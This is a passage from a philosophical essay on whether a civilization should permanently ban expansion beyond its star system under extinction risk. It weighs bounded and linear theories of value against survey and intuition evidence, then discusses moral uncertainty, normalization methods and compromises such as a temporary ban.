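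Confinement limits the worst case to a single star system, but it can still be worse than extinction. If value is g/(g + 1) − b, a flourishing solar system is worth 0.5 and an infernal one −1, so a securely confined civilization is better than extinction only if the chance of an infernal outcome is below one third. If the half-saturation point is 0.01 instead of 1, and harms still match goods at small scales, the threshold falls to about 1%, because a solar system of suffering is then about a hundred times as bad as a flourishing one is good.

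The ban could also fail, and a cruel regime could then spread across the accessible universe. That outcome would be worth about −10²², so confinement is better than extinction only if the chance of this happening stays below about 5 × 10⁻²³ over the civilization's whole future. No institution could guarantee that. Someone who accepts limited goods and unlimited harms and chooses by expected value should therefore rank extinction above restraint and restraint above expansion.

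This ranking depends entirely on tiny probabilities of enormous harm, the kind of reasoning that an upper limit on goods was meant to avoid. People who adopt an upper limit for that reason have a motive to add a lower limit too, even if it has to be very low. If no future can be worse than −100, for instance, confinement is better than extinction as long as the combined chance of a failed ban and a cosmic hell is below about 0.5%. Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection to lower limits still applies, since a world near −100 could become vastly worse while its value barely fell.

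MacAskill notes in a footnote that these theories might not favor extinction if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and were more likely to fill it with suffering. If the chance of alien settlement is about even, as he suggests elsewhere, aliens would need to be more than twice as likely as we are to fill it with suffering. This possibility would favor expansion but not restraint, because a confined civilization leaves the other galaxies as open to aliens as an extinct one does.

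Suffering-focused writers, who give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, reach similar rankings without any limit on goods. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, some of these views imply that widely settling other star systems would be a catastrophe no matter how people divided the stars, and that the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. A permanent ban on expansion would achieve nearly the same result.

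Others would go further than confinement. Knutsson (2024) holds that the best possible population size is zero, that happiness can never make up for misery, and that positive welfare does not exist. He draws on Hermann Vetter, who wrote in 1971 that "if mankind ceases to exist, all suffering is extinguished perfectly", and on Clark Wolf, who ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Christoph Fehige compares a satisfied life to a barrel full to the rim, which can lose water but cannot become any fuller.

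Critics object that such views make it wrong to have children, which most people find implausible. Knutsson replies that popular opinion is hardly an argument and that a theory of population need not permit procreation. The dispute depends on whether a joyful life is good in itself or merely lacks anything bad. Anyone who thinks an otherwise wonderful life with one mild headache is no worse than nothing has to reject Knutsson's position.

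On such a view, the simple break-even rule is reversed. Extinction still has a value of 0, but both surviving civilizations have negative values, say −F for the confined one and −G for the expanding one. If catastrophe means painless extinction, going ahead with the technology is better than restraint when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 − F/G, so a greater danger makes the technology more attractive. If suffering grows in proportion to resources, that threshold is 1 − 10⁻²², and restraint is better at any lower risk. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what people are permitted to do. Knutsson lists how much to spend on preventing extinction among the questions that still need research.

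## What surveys, choices and intuitions show about diminishing returns

Theories that put an upper limit on value rarely specify that limit. People who place it low usually do so because certain choices seem clearly right or wrong to them. Evidence about such judgments comes from imagined gambles, surveys about populations, payments for good causes, and studies of income and happiness. Much of this evidence measures how resources improve a single life, but the share of value a restrained civilization keeps depends mainly on how the value of many lives adds up.

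### Gambles with a whole civilization

A gamble between the best future and extinction measures all three steps from resources to value at once. If someone prefers a guaranteed future to a gamble with probability s of the best future and extinction otherwise, they put f above s.

The firmest judgment of this kind is the refusal to give up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction. If they are right about how hard a near-best future is to reach, people should prefer the 60–40 gamble to many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

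Long-shot gambles are easy to refuse, but defenders of a ban that prevents a 20% risk of extinction must also refuse a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. Few people can have a settled view about whether to take that gamble.

Intuitions about a gamble between futures of definite size put very different lower bounds on f, depending on the assumed curve. Suppose the choice is between Common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. On the total view the gamble is better, since a tenth of twenty is two, but taking it seems reckless. If it is reckless, twenty utopias are less than ten times as good as one. For a power function xᵃ, a must then be below 0.77, which allows an f as low as 10⁻¹⁷ for one star system out of 10²². For the bounded function x/(x + k), k must be below 18 star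 systems, so f is above 0.05.

Some people accept such gambles. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He asked Sam Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play it and keep going, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing, provided that the two Earths could never interact, because otherwise people from the first might have colonized the second anyway and the copy would add less than a full Earth. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence.

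Each round offers a 51% chance of doubling the player's star systems and a 49% chance of losing everything. A player who accepts every round must think that each doubling multiplies value by at least 1/0.51, or 1.96. Starting from one star system, 73 doublings reach almost 10²². The chance of surviving all of them is about 4.5 × 10⁻²², and the expected number of star systems is 4.2. A player who values resources logarithmically, measuring them in units of the sunlight reaching Earth, would refuse the first round, because a second solar system adds only 3% to the value of the first.

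| Judgment | Share kept that it implies (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Refuse a 0.001% chance of a near-best future | above 0.00001 |
| Refuse a 0.1% chance of any better future | above 0.001 |
| Refuse a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large | above 10⁻¹⁷ (power function) or 0.05 (bounded function) |
| Refuse a 60% chance of a near-best future | above 0.54 |
| Accept a 51% chance of doubling, however often | at most about 4.5 × 10⁻²² |

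Bankman-Fried's answer is weak evidence for linear value, since he was applying a theory he already held. He told Cowen he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case, who described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Most people would probably share the judge's disapproval.

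### What a refusal measures

A person may refuse a gamble because they dislike risk, even if each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* contains an example in which every unit of some good adds the same amount to a person's utility. Most people think this person may take 30 units for certain instead of an even chance of 100 units or nothing, although the gamble has an expected value of 50 units.

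Weighting good outcomes by a power of their probability allows for such caution, and any power above 1.7 makes the 30 certain units better. But ordinary caution of this sort cannot explain why people refuse the cosmic long shots. Someone who valued star systems linearly, and still preferred one for certain to a 0.1% chance of 10²², would need a power above 7.3. That person would also prefer one unit for certain to an even chance of 100, which is far more caution than most people would defend.

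Other motives are harder to rule out. MacAskill allows that a better gamble can still be wrong to choose, so some people may refuse it only because they think nobody should take huge risks on behalf of others. Their refusal is no evidence about f. A guaranteed utopia also protects people alive today and everyone they love, which matters to respondents even when they are asked only about the value of the whole future.

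The closest thing to a poll on such gambles is a set of straw polls about a single life, which MacAskill and Guive Assadi mention in *Beyond Existential Risk*. People were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the rest of an ordinary life is more than half as good as endless bliss. For someone with forty years left, a bounded function of years lived would have to reach half its maximum in under forty years, even ignoring the difference in the quality of experiences. MacAskill and Assadi caution that a simple desire not to die may have influenced the answers.

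MacAskill and Assadi also propose two choices that don't involve death. Both offer ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of your life. In the first, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral on balance. In the second, described earlier, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience for certain. The two alternatives contain almost the same expected amount of bliss, since 0.1% of ten years is about three and a half days. They think the guaranteed ten good years are better in both cases, or that the answer is at least unclear. The second choice involves no risk, so caution can't explain a preference for the ten good years there.

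Researchers could use the same method for civilizations by asking people to choose between a flourishing solar system that lasts a billion years and a flourishing accessible universe that lasts a million years and then ends painlessly. On the total view, the second is about 10¹⁹ times as good. The choice involves no gamble, so preferring the first would be evidence of diminishing returns to scale, though it might also reflect concern for how long humanity lasts.

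### Surveys about populations

Surveys that ask people to compare populations are directly relevant to how the value of lives adds up. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments for *Population ethical intuitions*, with 5,776 participants in total. They found almost no earlier psychological research on the subject.

In three of the experiments, participants weighed happiness against suffering in an existing population. They thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. In an example from the paper, a world of 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people becomes, forty years later, a world of 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people. The world has improved if both kinds of life count equally, but it has become worse if an unhappy life counts more than four times as much as a happy one, because the change adds four happy people for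 each unhappy one.

In two more experiments, participants saw it as good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against the view that extra happy lives add nothing, a view that would make the size of a civilization irrelevant.

The last four experiments compared total with average welfare, and participants cared about both. They cared enough about the average to prefer adding suffering people to an already miserable world, provided the newcomers suffered less than the average. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the larger total.

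A concern for both totals and averages resembles variable-value views, on which value levels off as the population grows. But the participants judged which population was better, not how much better, so their answers cannot show where the leveling off begins. The answers also cannot distinguish the total view from a bounded total, which differs from it only in how it ranks gambles.

In an earlier study by the economist Spears (2017), which Caviola and colleagues discuss, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. Only 46% thought that the larger population with excellent lives was better than the smaller one. Anyone who believes that ten billion excellent lives at a time are as good as any larger number should think that a civilization confined to Earth loses no value at any given moment. But participants may have pictured the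 larger population crowded onto one planet, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would value people spread over many planets.

Other results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Starmans and Bloom (2015) found that the vast majority of participants preferred one person at the top of a five-point happiness scale to fifteen people at the bottom. The bottom point meant "very sad", so participants may have thought those fifteen lives were worse than nothing, in which case the total view also favors the one happy person. In a pilot study with 14 participants, Rozin and Royzman (2001) described a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of happy recipients would change their mind. They may think the combined value of brief pleasures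 has a low limit, or they may object to hurting one person to benefit others.

Answers may also depend on which options a survey presents. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the finding that people see adding happy lives as being as good as adding unhappy lives is bad. He expects people to care less about adding happy lives when that would lead to something like the Repugnant Conclusion, especially after reflection.

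Descriptions of ideal societies get lukewarm ratings as well. *Why describing utopia goes badly*, a Cold Takes post, reports a survey in which several hundred people rated existing descriptions of utopia, chosen for their appeal, and some newly invented ones. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. If most people thought a small, peaceful and happy society was nearly perfect, the scores would probably be higher. But the ratings don't measure what share of the best feasible value a society achieves, and the descriptions may simply have been unattractive.

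### Payments for birds and lives

Researchers can also vary the size of a benefit and ask what people would pay for it. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

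If these payments measured value, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds would raise value by 10%, which corresponds to a power function with an exponent a of about 0.02. Over the 22 powers of ten between one star system and all of them, this gives an f of 0.35. So even people as insensitive to the number of star systems as these respondents were to the number of birds should accept up to a 65% risk of extinction for a chance at the accessible universe. An f of 0.8 would require even less sensitivity, although the differences between the groups were small enough that the true effect of the number of birds could be zero.

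Other experiments have found more sensitivity. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell described two risks of death from drinking water, one about 600 times as large as the other. People would pay $15.23 to remove the larger risk and $3.78 to remove the smaller, a roughly fourfold difference that corresponds to an a of about 0.22 and an f of about 0.00002.

Psychologists and economists disagree about what the bird experiment shows. Daniel Kahneman argued that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and put a price on the feeling it gives them, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer. Critics such as the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that respondents were also told what fraction of the bird population was at stake: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%", which a reasonable person might treat as equally small. Carson reviewed many similar experiments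 and found that people usually do pay more for larger amounts.

Payments would be a poor measure of value even without these problems. People have limited budgets and know that others can contribute, so someone who thinks 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000 has no reason to offer a hundred times as much money.

Experiments on how people value human lives suggest that they often respond to the proportion of lives saved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked participants to rate programs that would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water. Participants rated the program more highly when the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. No function of the number of lives saved can explain this difference, however sharply it levels off, because the number was the same in both cases.

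The same effect could distort judgments about confinement. A restrained civilization sounds like a triumph when described as a hundred billion happy people alive at any time, and like a failure when described as using 10⁻²² of the available stars. MacAskill mentions the payment evidence in a footnote and observes that if such answers are simply irrational, common-sense ethics is insensitive to scale but shouldn't be.

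### Income, happiness and sensation

Economists have much better data on the second of the three steps, how money improves a person's life. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, 2008) used six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries to estimate the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The combined estimate was 1.26, and the six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34. At 1.26, doubling a person's income reduces the benefit of one more dollar by 58%.

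If the elasticity is exactly 1, individual welfare is the logarithm of income and has no ceiling. Any higher elasticity implies a ceiling, and an estimate of 1.26 is only slightly above 1. At 1.26, a person whose income is fifty times the level at which life is barely worth living would have 64% of the highest possible welfare. The data cover only ordinary incomes, and a small error in the estimate could mean there is no ceiling.

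Studies have also disagreed about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-being*, found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, although people with higher incomes still rated their lives more highly. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) asked people about their feelings at random moments through a phone app and found no such plateau. *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023), by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, reanalyzed the data and found a plateau only among the least happy fifth or so of people, above about $100,000. For most people, happiness kept rising roughly with the logarithm of income.

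The logarithmic law for how people perceive light, sound and weight also shows diminishing returns. It rests on the finding that the smallest change people can notice is roughly a constant fraction of what is already there. If each noticeable step feels equally large, going from ten candles to a hundred adds as much perceived brightness as going from one to ten. The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that power functions fit better, with an exponent of about a third for brightness but about 3.5 for electric shock, whose perceived strength grows much faster than the current. Both laws describe the sensations of a single observer. Ten lamps in ten rooms, each with its own observer, produce ten times as many sensations as one lamp with one observer, so neither law gives a reason to think that ten happy planets are less than ten times as good as one.

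### Jones's model

The simplest version of Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* shows how the acceptable risk depends on the curvature of individual welfare. A technology raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like, then stop permanently. Each additional year of use brings 10% more consumption and a 1% risk of losing everything, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that this ratio is currently about six in the United States.

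How quickly the ratio rises from six to ten depends on the curvature of the welfare function. With logarithmic welfare, the ratio rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten and people stop. With an elasticity of 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster, and the ratio reaches ten after consumption rises by only 57%. The table gives the results of Jones's formula, including one for Layard and colleagues' estimate.

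| Elasticity of marginal utility | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.26 | 3.7-fold | 13 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

These risks apply only when a fixed number of people grow richer. If the population instead grows by 10% a year at a constant standard of living, total welfare also grows by 10% a year. On the total view, this growth outweighs a 1% annual risk, so there is never a reason to stop. Ignoring the limits on travel between stars, multiplying the population by 10²² would take about 507 years, and people would have a 0.6% chance of surviving that long. On the total view, the attempt would be worthwhile for any elasticity in the table.

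A smaller change to the model, in which the technology also lengthens lives, has a similar effect. Jones points out that people should then accept more risk, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. People who care about their expected years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of death for a technology that doubled everyone's remaining lifespan at the current standard of living.

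Bankman-Fried's view of philanthropy relies on the same distinction. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that utilitarian donors may end up as the richest people in the world, because they are neutral about risk and their spending on others does not have the diminishing returns of personal consumption. Bankman-Fried thought there was probably some truth to this, and added that people who want to help the world might be overrepresented among both the most and the least successful.

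### Whether to trust intuitions about scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that small futures seem better than they are. They compare this with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to believe that one more thing would make life almost perfect and then to want something else once they have it. Common-sense utopia may look nearly ideal to us, but its inhabitants might get used to it and see as much room for improvement as we see in our own world. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the comparison can mislead, because people in a small civilization could change their preferences to be content with a mediocre situation.

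The treadmill gives limited support to a low f. If people grow used to any improvement, they would also grow used to a civilization of 10²² star systems, and it would stop seeming nearly perfect.

A stronger reason for doubt is that large numbers are hard to picture. Nobody can imagine a hundred billion people, let alone 10²² times as many, and the bird experiment suggests that intuition can already fail at 200,000. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, a 2026 article on medical ethics, discusses how to weigh risks to research participants against benefits to a very large number of patients. It argues that relying on bare intuition makes it impossible to explain why one judgment is correct and another is not, and hard to ensure that two judges weigh things the same way. The same problems apply to the 0.8 that bounded theories might assign to Common-sense utopia. Intuition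 does not distinguish 0.8 from 0.7 or 0.9, yet the break-even risk is 30% at 0.7 and 10% at 0.9.

But moral theories also have to be tested against intuitions. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting principles and judgments to each other. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* uses the idea to defend surveys of the public, arguing that if philosophers reach a conclusion very different from what most people think, they may need to re-examine their reasoning. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether utilitarianism or our intuitions are at fault when the two conflict.

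The total view also rests on intuitions, such as that saving two people is better than saving one and that a life matters equally wherever it is. These intuitions concern small numbers, which people handle fairly well, so a critic of the low limit can trust them while rejecting intuitions about galaxies. But the total view also claims that lives keep adding up in the same way at 10⁴⁹, a number no one can picture. If intuition is unreliable at that scale, the refusal of the 99.9% gamble is much weaker evidence, and there is also much less reason to be confident that the total view still holds there.

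The utopia twenty times the size is a better test because the multiple is smaller. People might still misjudge it, since two trillion is no easier to picture than a hundred billion. But difficulty with large numbers alone would not explain why a larger hell seems so much worse. People may count victims more carefully than beneficiaries, which could be a bias or could reflect a real difference between suffering and happiness.

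Caviola and colleagues found that participants moved toward favoring larger totals when they thought harder, as we would expect if the attachment to small, excellent populations is partly a quick reaction. This gives the critics of small utopias some support. But a preference for a larger total does not settle whether 10²² flourishing star systems are 10²² times as good as one, or only slightly better.

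## Uncertainty and compromise between satiable and insatiable values

Even after weighing all of this evidence, a person may be unsure whether value grows in proportion to resources or levels off at a point that a single solar system's resources could reach. They still have to decide whether to support a ban. One common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The person assigns each view a probability, called a credence, and chooses the option with the highest average value across the views, weighted by credence.

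### Averaging three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views, each held with a credence of one third.

| Future | No limit on value | Limit in both directions | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of Common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53 (the essay gives 54%). If a restrained civilization would be as good as Common-sense utopia, f is 0.53 and p* is 47% by the break-even rule.

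p* is about 0.2 + 0.8c, where c is the person's credence in the linear view, the one without limits. It is 28% at a credence of 10%, 60% at 50%, and 92% at 90%. The exact figure on the linear view hardly affects p*, which stays at 47% when that figure is lowered from 0.0001 to the strictly linear 10⁻²².

These figures depend on a choice of scale. A view's ranking of gambles determines its values only up to a choice of zero point and unit, so multiplying every number in the linear column by ten leaves the linear view's rankings unchanged. But it changes the average across views, giving an f of 0.13 and a p* of 87%. Multiplying by a hundred instead gives a p* of 98%. Anyone who averages across views needs a reason for choosing one unit over another.

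### Putting the views on a common scale

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) use average and total utilitarianism to illustrate the difficulty of comparing stakes across moral theories. Suppose an action would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Average utilitarians think it is wrong to do this, and total utilitarians think it is wrong not to. Neither theory determines how the two mistakes compare in size.

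An arbitrary choice of how to compare two theories can settle almost every decision in advance. If we assume that the total and average views agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view will decide nearly every real choice, even for someone who has far more credence in the average view, because real populations number in the billions. If we assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will decide nearly everything. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore propose a "principle of equal say", under which theories held with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions in general.

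The two works discuss several ways to set the scale:

- Fix extinction and the best feasible future at the same two values on every view, as in the table.
- Fix the whole range, so that the distance from the worst feasible future to the best is the same on every view.
- Equalize variance, so that value is equally spread out on every view. The spread is measured over the options a person might face, weighted by how likely the person thought each option before seeing any evidence (the person's prior).
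- Compare the views in pairs and look for something on which each pair agrees.

In the pairwise method, Moorhouse and MacAskill first compare the linear view with the view that has only an upper limit. On both, twice as much suffering is always twice as bad. Lowering the upper limit towards zero turns the second view into negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Utilitarians and negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both views. The two views with an upper limit agree about every choice between good futures, so the best feasible future should be equally good on both. Together, these comparisons make the difference in value between extinction and the best future 10,000 times as large on the linear view as on either of the others.

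Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table applies the methods to the numbers above, counting a near-best future as the best and dystopia as the worst. After averaging, extinction is again set to 0 and the best future to 1. The prior used for variance includes only the four futures in the earlier table. It gives the best future a 1% chance and splits the probability left after the worst future equally between utopia and extinction.

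| How the scale is set | p* for a ban (calculated) | Safety-focused option (calculated) | Upside-focused option (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and best future fixed | 47% | 0.53 | −333 |
| Whole range fixed | 60% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Equal variance, worst future has a 1% prior chance | 80% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Equal variance, worst future has a 0.01% prior chance | 84% | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Pairwise comparison | 99.97% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

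Depending on the method, the same person with the same credences should accept a ban at a 47% risk of extinction or refuse it at a 99.9% risk. The essay's comparison of the upside-focused and safety-focused options varies as much. When the values of extinction and the best future are fixed, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, because the 10% chance of dystopia counts for −1,000 on the view with no lower limit. Under pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option is far better than the safety-focused one. With equal variance, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two about equally good, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

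Judging by the two variance rows, this near tie seems to depend on the assumed prior. Making the dystopia a hundred times less likely in the prior cuts the spread of the view without a lower limit to a tenth. Equalizing variance then makes that view's unit ten times larger, and the dystopia outweighs everything else. Oddly, this means that the less likely someone first thought the dystopia was, the more weight they should give to a 10% chance of it.

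The figures for p* assume that catastrophe means extinction. If going ahead could also lead to the worst feasible future, the method that gives the lowest p* allows only an extremely small risk of it. By that method, an expansion with a 0.014% chance of that future and no other risk would be only as good as the ban.

### Objections to the methods

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that fixing the values of extinction and the best future makes moral weights depend on astronomy. From around the 1920s, cosmologists realized that the reachable universe is much larger than they had thought. Because the method fixes the best feasible future at 1, this discovery would have reduced the value of one flourishing star system on the linear view from, say, 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²², while leaving its value on the bounded views unchanged. In any choice with effects of a known size, the linear view would have kept only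 a billionth of its weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that learning the universe is bigger should make unbounded views irrelevant. The other methods that fix two extreme outcomes, including fixing the range, have the same defect. The method keeps p* for the ban at 47% before and after the discovery, but only by changing the right answer to ordinary choices that have nothing to do with distant galaxies.

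Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also object that fixing the range gives too much influence to theories on which almost every option falls into one of two classes. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer at the door is looking for her family. If the two theories have the same range, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. A theory with a very low upper limit on value gets too much influence in a similar way, because on that theory nearly every future is either about as good as extinction or nearly perfect.

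They prefer variance because they can derive it from reasonable assumptions under both of their precise definitions of "equal say". They use a single scale across all the decisions a person might face, since a new scale for each decision can lead people to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Their scale uses the prior, so later discoveries in astronomy don't change it.

However, a prior has to allow for universes of many sizes. On the linear view, the largest universes account for most of the spread, so the unit for that view becomes small and the view may have little influence in a universe as modest as ours seems to be. Similarly, total utilitarians in Dai's parliament trade away their votes in small universes. Setting a separate scale for each possible size would avoid this, but the result would again depend on astronomy. The blog post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes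 that a method of this kind gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

Scales based on outcomes of a known size have the opposite problem, which is fanaticism. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions that one could assume all views agree about the difference in value between the actual world and one where you stub your toe. Suppose that a linear and a bounded view agree about such small changes, and that the bounded view has a half-saturation point of one star system. Filling the accessible universe is then 10²² times as valuable on the linear view as on the bounded one. Even with a credence of one in a billion in the linear view, f is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so being nearly certain that value levels off would not justify a ban. The pairwise method has a milder form of the problem. With a credence of one in 10,000 in the linear view and the rest in the bounded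 ones, p* is 60% instead of 20%.

Critics of equal say reply that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't, and that if the stakes are enormous according to a theory, an honest comparison should show that. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say reflects how theories really compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators on the problem, concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

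Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion, but they think the most plausible methods give the linear view more influence than the bounded ones over choices between good futures. So 47% looks like a low estimate of p* for someone with equal credence in the three views. To defend a ban at a 20% risk of extinction, a person must either be nearly sure that value levels off early or reject averaging.

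### Values that a small share can satisfy

Averaging produces a single verdict for or against the ban. Many disagreements have a better solution, because people with different values often want different amounts of resources.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2018) considers a world made immensely rich by machines far more intelligent than humans. It calls values resource-satiable when a small fraction of total wealth would nearly fulfil them. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings, 5% of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its GDP. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% might then matter little, but it would matter a great deal that it gave something.

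Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a planner who cares mostly about people who like cheap meat and only a little about farm animals. In a poor economy, this planner allows factory farming. If the economy grows enough, the planner discourages it, because the cost of doing so becomes trivial. Only a planner who cares nothing for animals would allow it however rich the economy became. The paper concludes that in a very rich future, it matters most that altruism doesn't fall to zero. It calls this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity.

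They offer several reasons to want such a future. Many people alive today would prefer it, especially those who now lack the resources to achieve their modest aims. People who feel a duty to be generous could fulfill it while giving up almost nothing. And someone unsure which values are right would be foolish to neglect any that take very few resources to satisfy.

The argument applies even more strongly to the accessible universe. With a half-saturation point of 0.01 star systems, a civilization gets 99% of the possible value from one star system, which is 10⁻²² of what is available. If people with satiable values keep that system for themselves, the value achievable under insatiable values, such as the total view, falls by a fraction of only 10⁻²².

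Bostrom and colleagues limit the argument to values that compete with others only for resources and face no direct opposition. Some objections to expansion fall outside that limit. Someone who thinks people should leave the stars alone will not be satisfied with one untouched galaxy, and someone who thinks any large civilization will contain unacceptable suffering gains nothing from controlling a peaceful part of it. The argument also doesn't cover the risk of catastrophe, because a guaranteed share of resources is worthless if an attempt at expansion kills everyone.

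### Whether self-interest runs out

If people have quasilinear utility, with diminishing returns to spending on themselves and constant returns to spending on moral causes, they will spend a larger share of their income on moral causes as they grow richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is the logarithm of the dollars they spend on themselves plus one millionth of each dollar they spend on moral causes. They will spend at most a million dollars on themselves, because beyond that another dollar gives them more satisfaction when spent on moral causes. With ten million dollars they spend 90% on moral causes, and with a billion they spend 99.9%.

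Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that diminishing returns will raise the share of resources spent altruistically but doubts that altruism will take most of them. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Within rich countries, people with more money may even give a smaller proportion of it. Some personal wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, also have no obvious limit.

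A restrained civilization that used the whole solar system could probably satisfy most personal wants for health, comfort and company, but not wants that grow without limit. The latter are not necessarily selfish or morally good. Forethought points out that people may also spend their surplus on a mistaken ideology. Demand for distant galaxies may therefore be large even if few people hold the total view.

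Bostrom and colleagues add that people also have diminishing returns to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. So most people have a reason to want power over a ban to be widely spread, because losing all control would hurt them far more than extra control could benefit them.

### Dividing space and dividing time

Forethought describes a trade between a majority who think that something like Common-sense utopia is nearly perfect and a minority who are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other accessible galaxies, each group gets a future almost as good as possible by its own standards, because the minority gives up only about one 20-billionth of the galaxies and the majority gives up almost nothing it cares about.

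A permanent ban makes this trade impossible. It gives people with satiable values a nearly ideal future, while people with linear values lose nearly everything. But the trade works only if expansion is safe, which supporters of a ban deny. While the danger lasts, the groups can divide time instead of space by agreeing to a ban now and expansion later. The linear side loses very little from a long delay, since waiting a million years puts only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

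The next table compares the policies in a simple case. Going ahead now carries a 20% risk of extinction. A safe ban lasting a million years lets people reduce the risk to 2% before they leave. Permanent restraint keeps a share of cosmic value equal to 0.99 for people with satiable values and 10⁻²² for people with linear ones.

| Policy | Satiable values (calculated) | Linear values (calculated) |
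|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permanent ban | 0.99 | 10⁻²² |
| Ban, then expansion | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ban, then expansion, with a 10% chance that the ban never ends | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Both groups prefer the temporary ban to going ahead now. People with linear values should accept it as long as the chance that it becomes permanent stays below about 18%.

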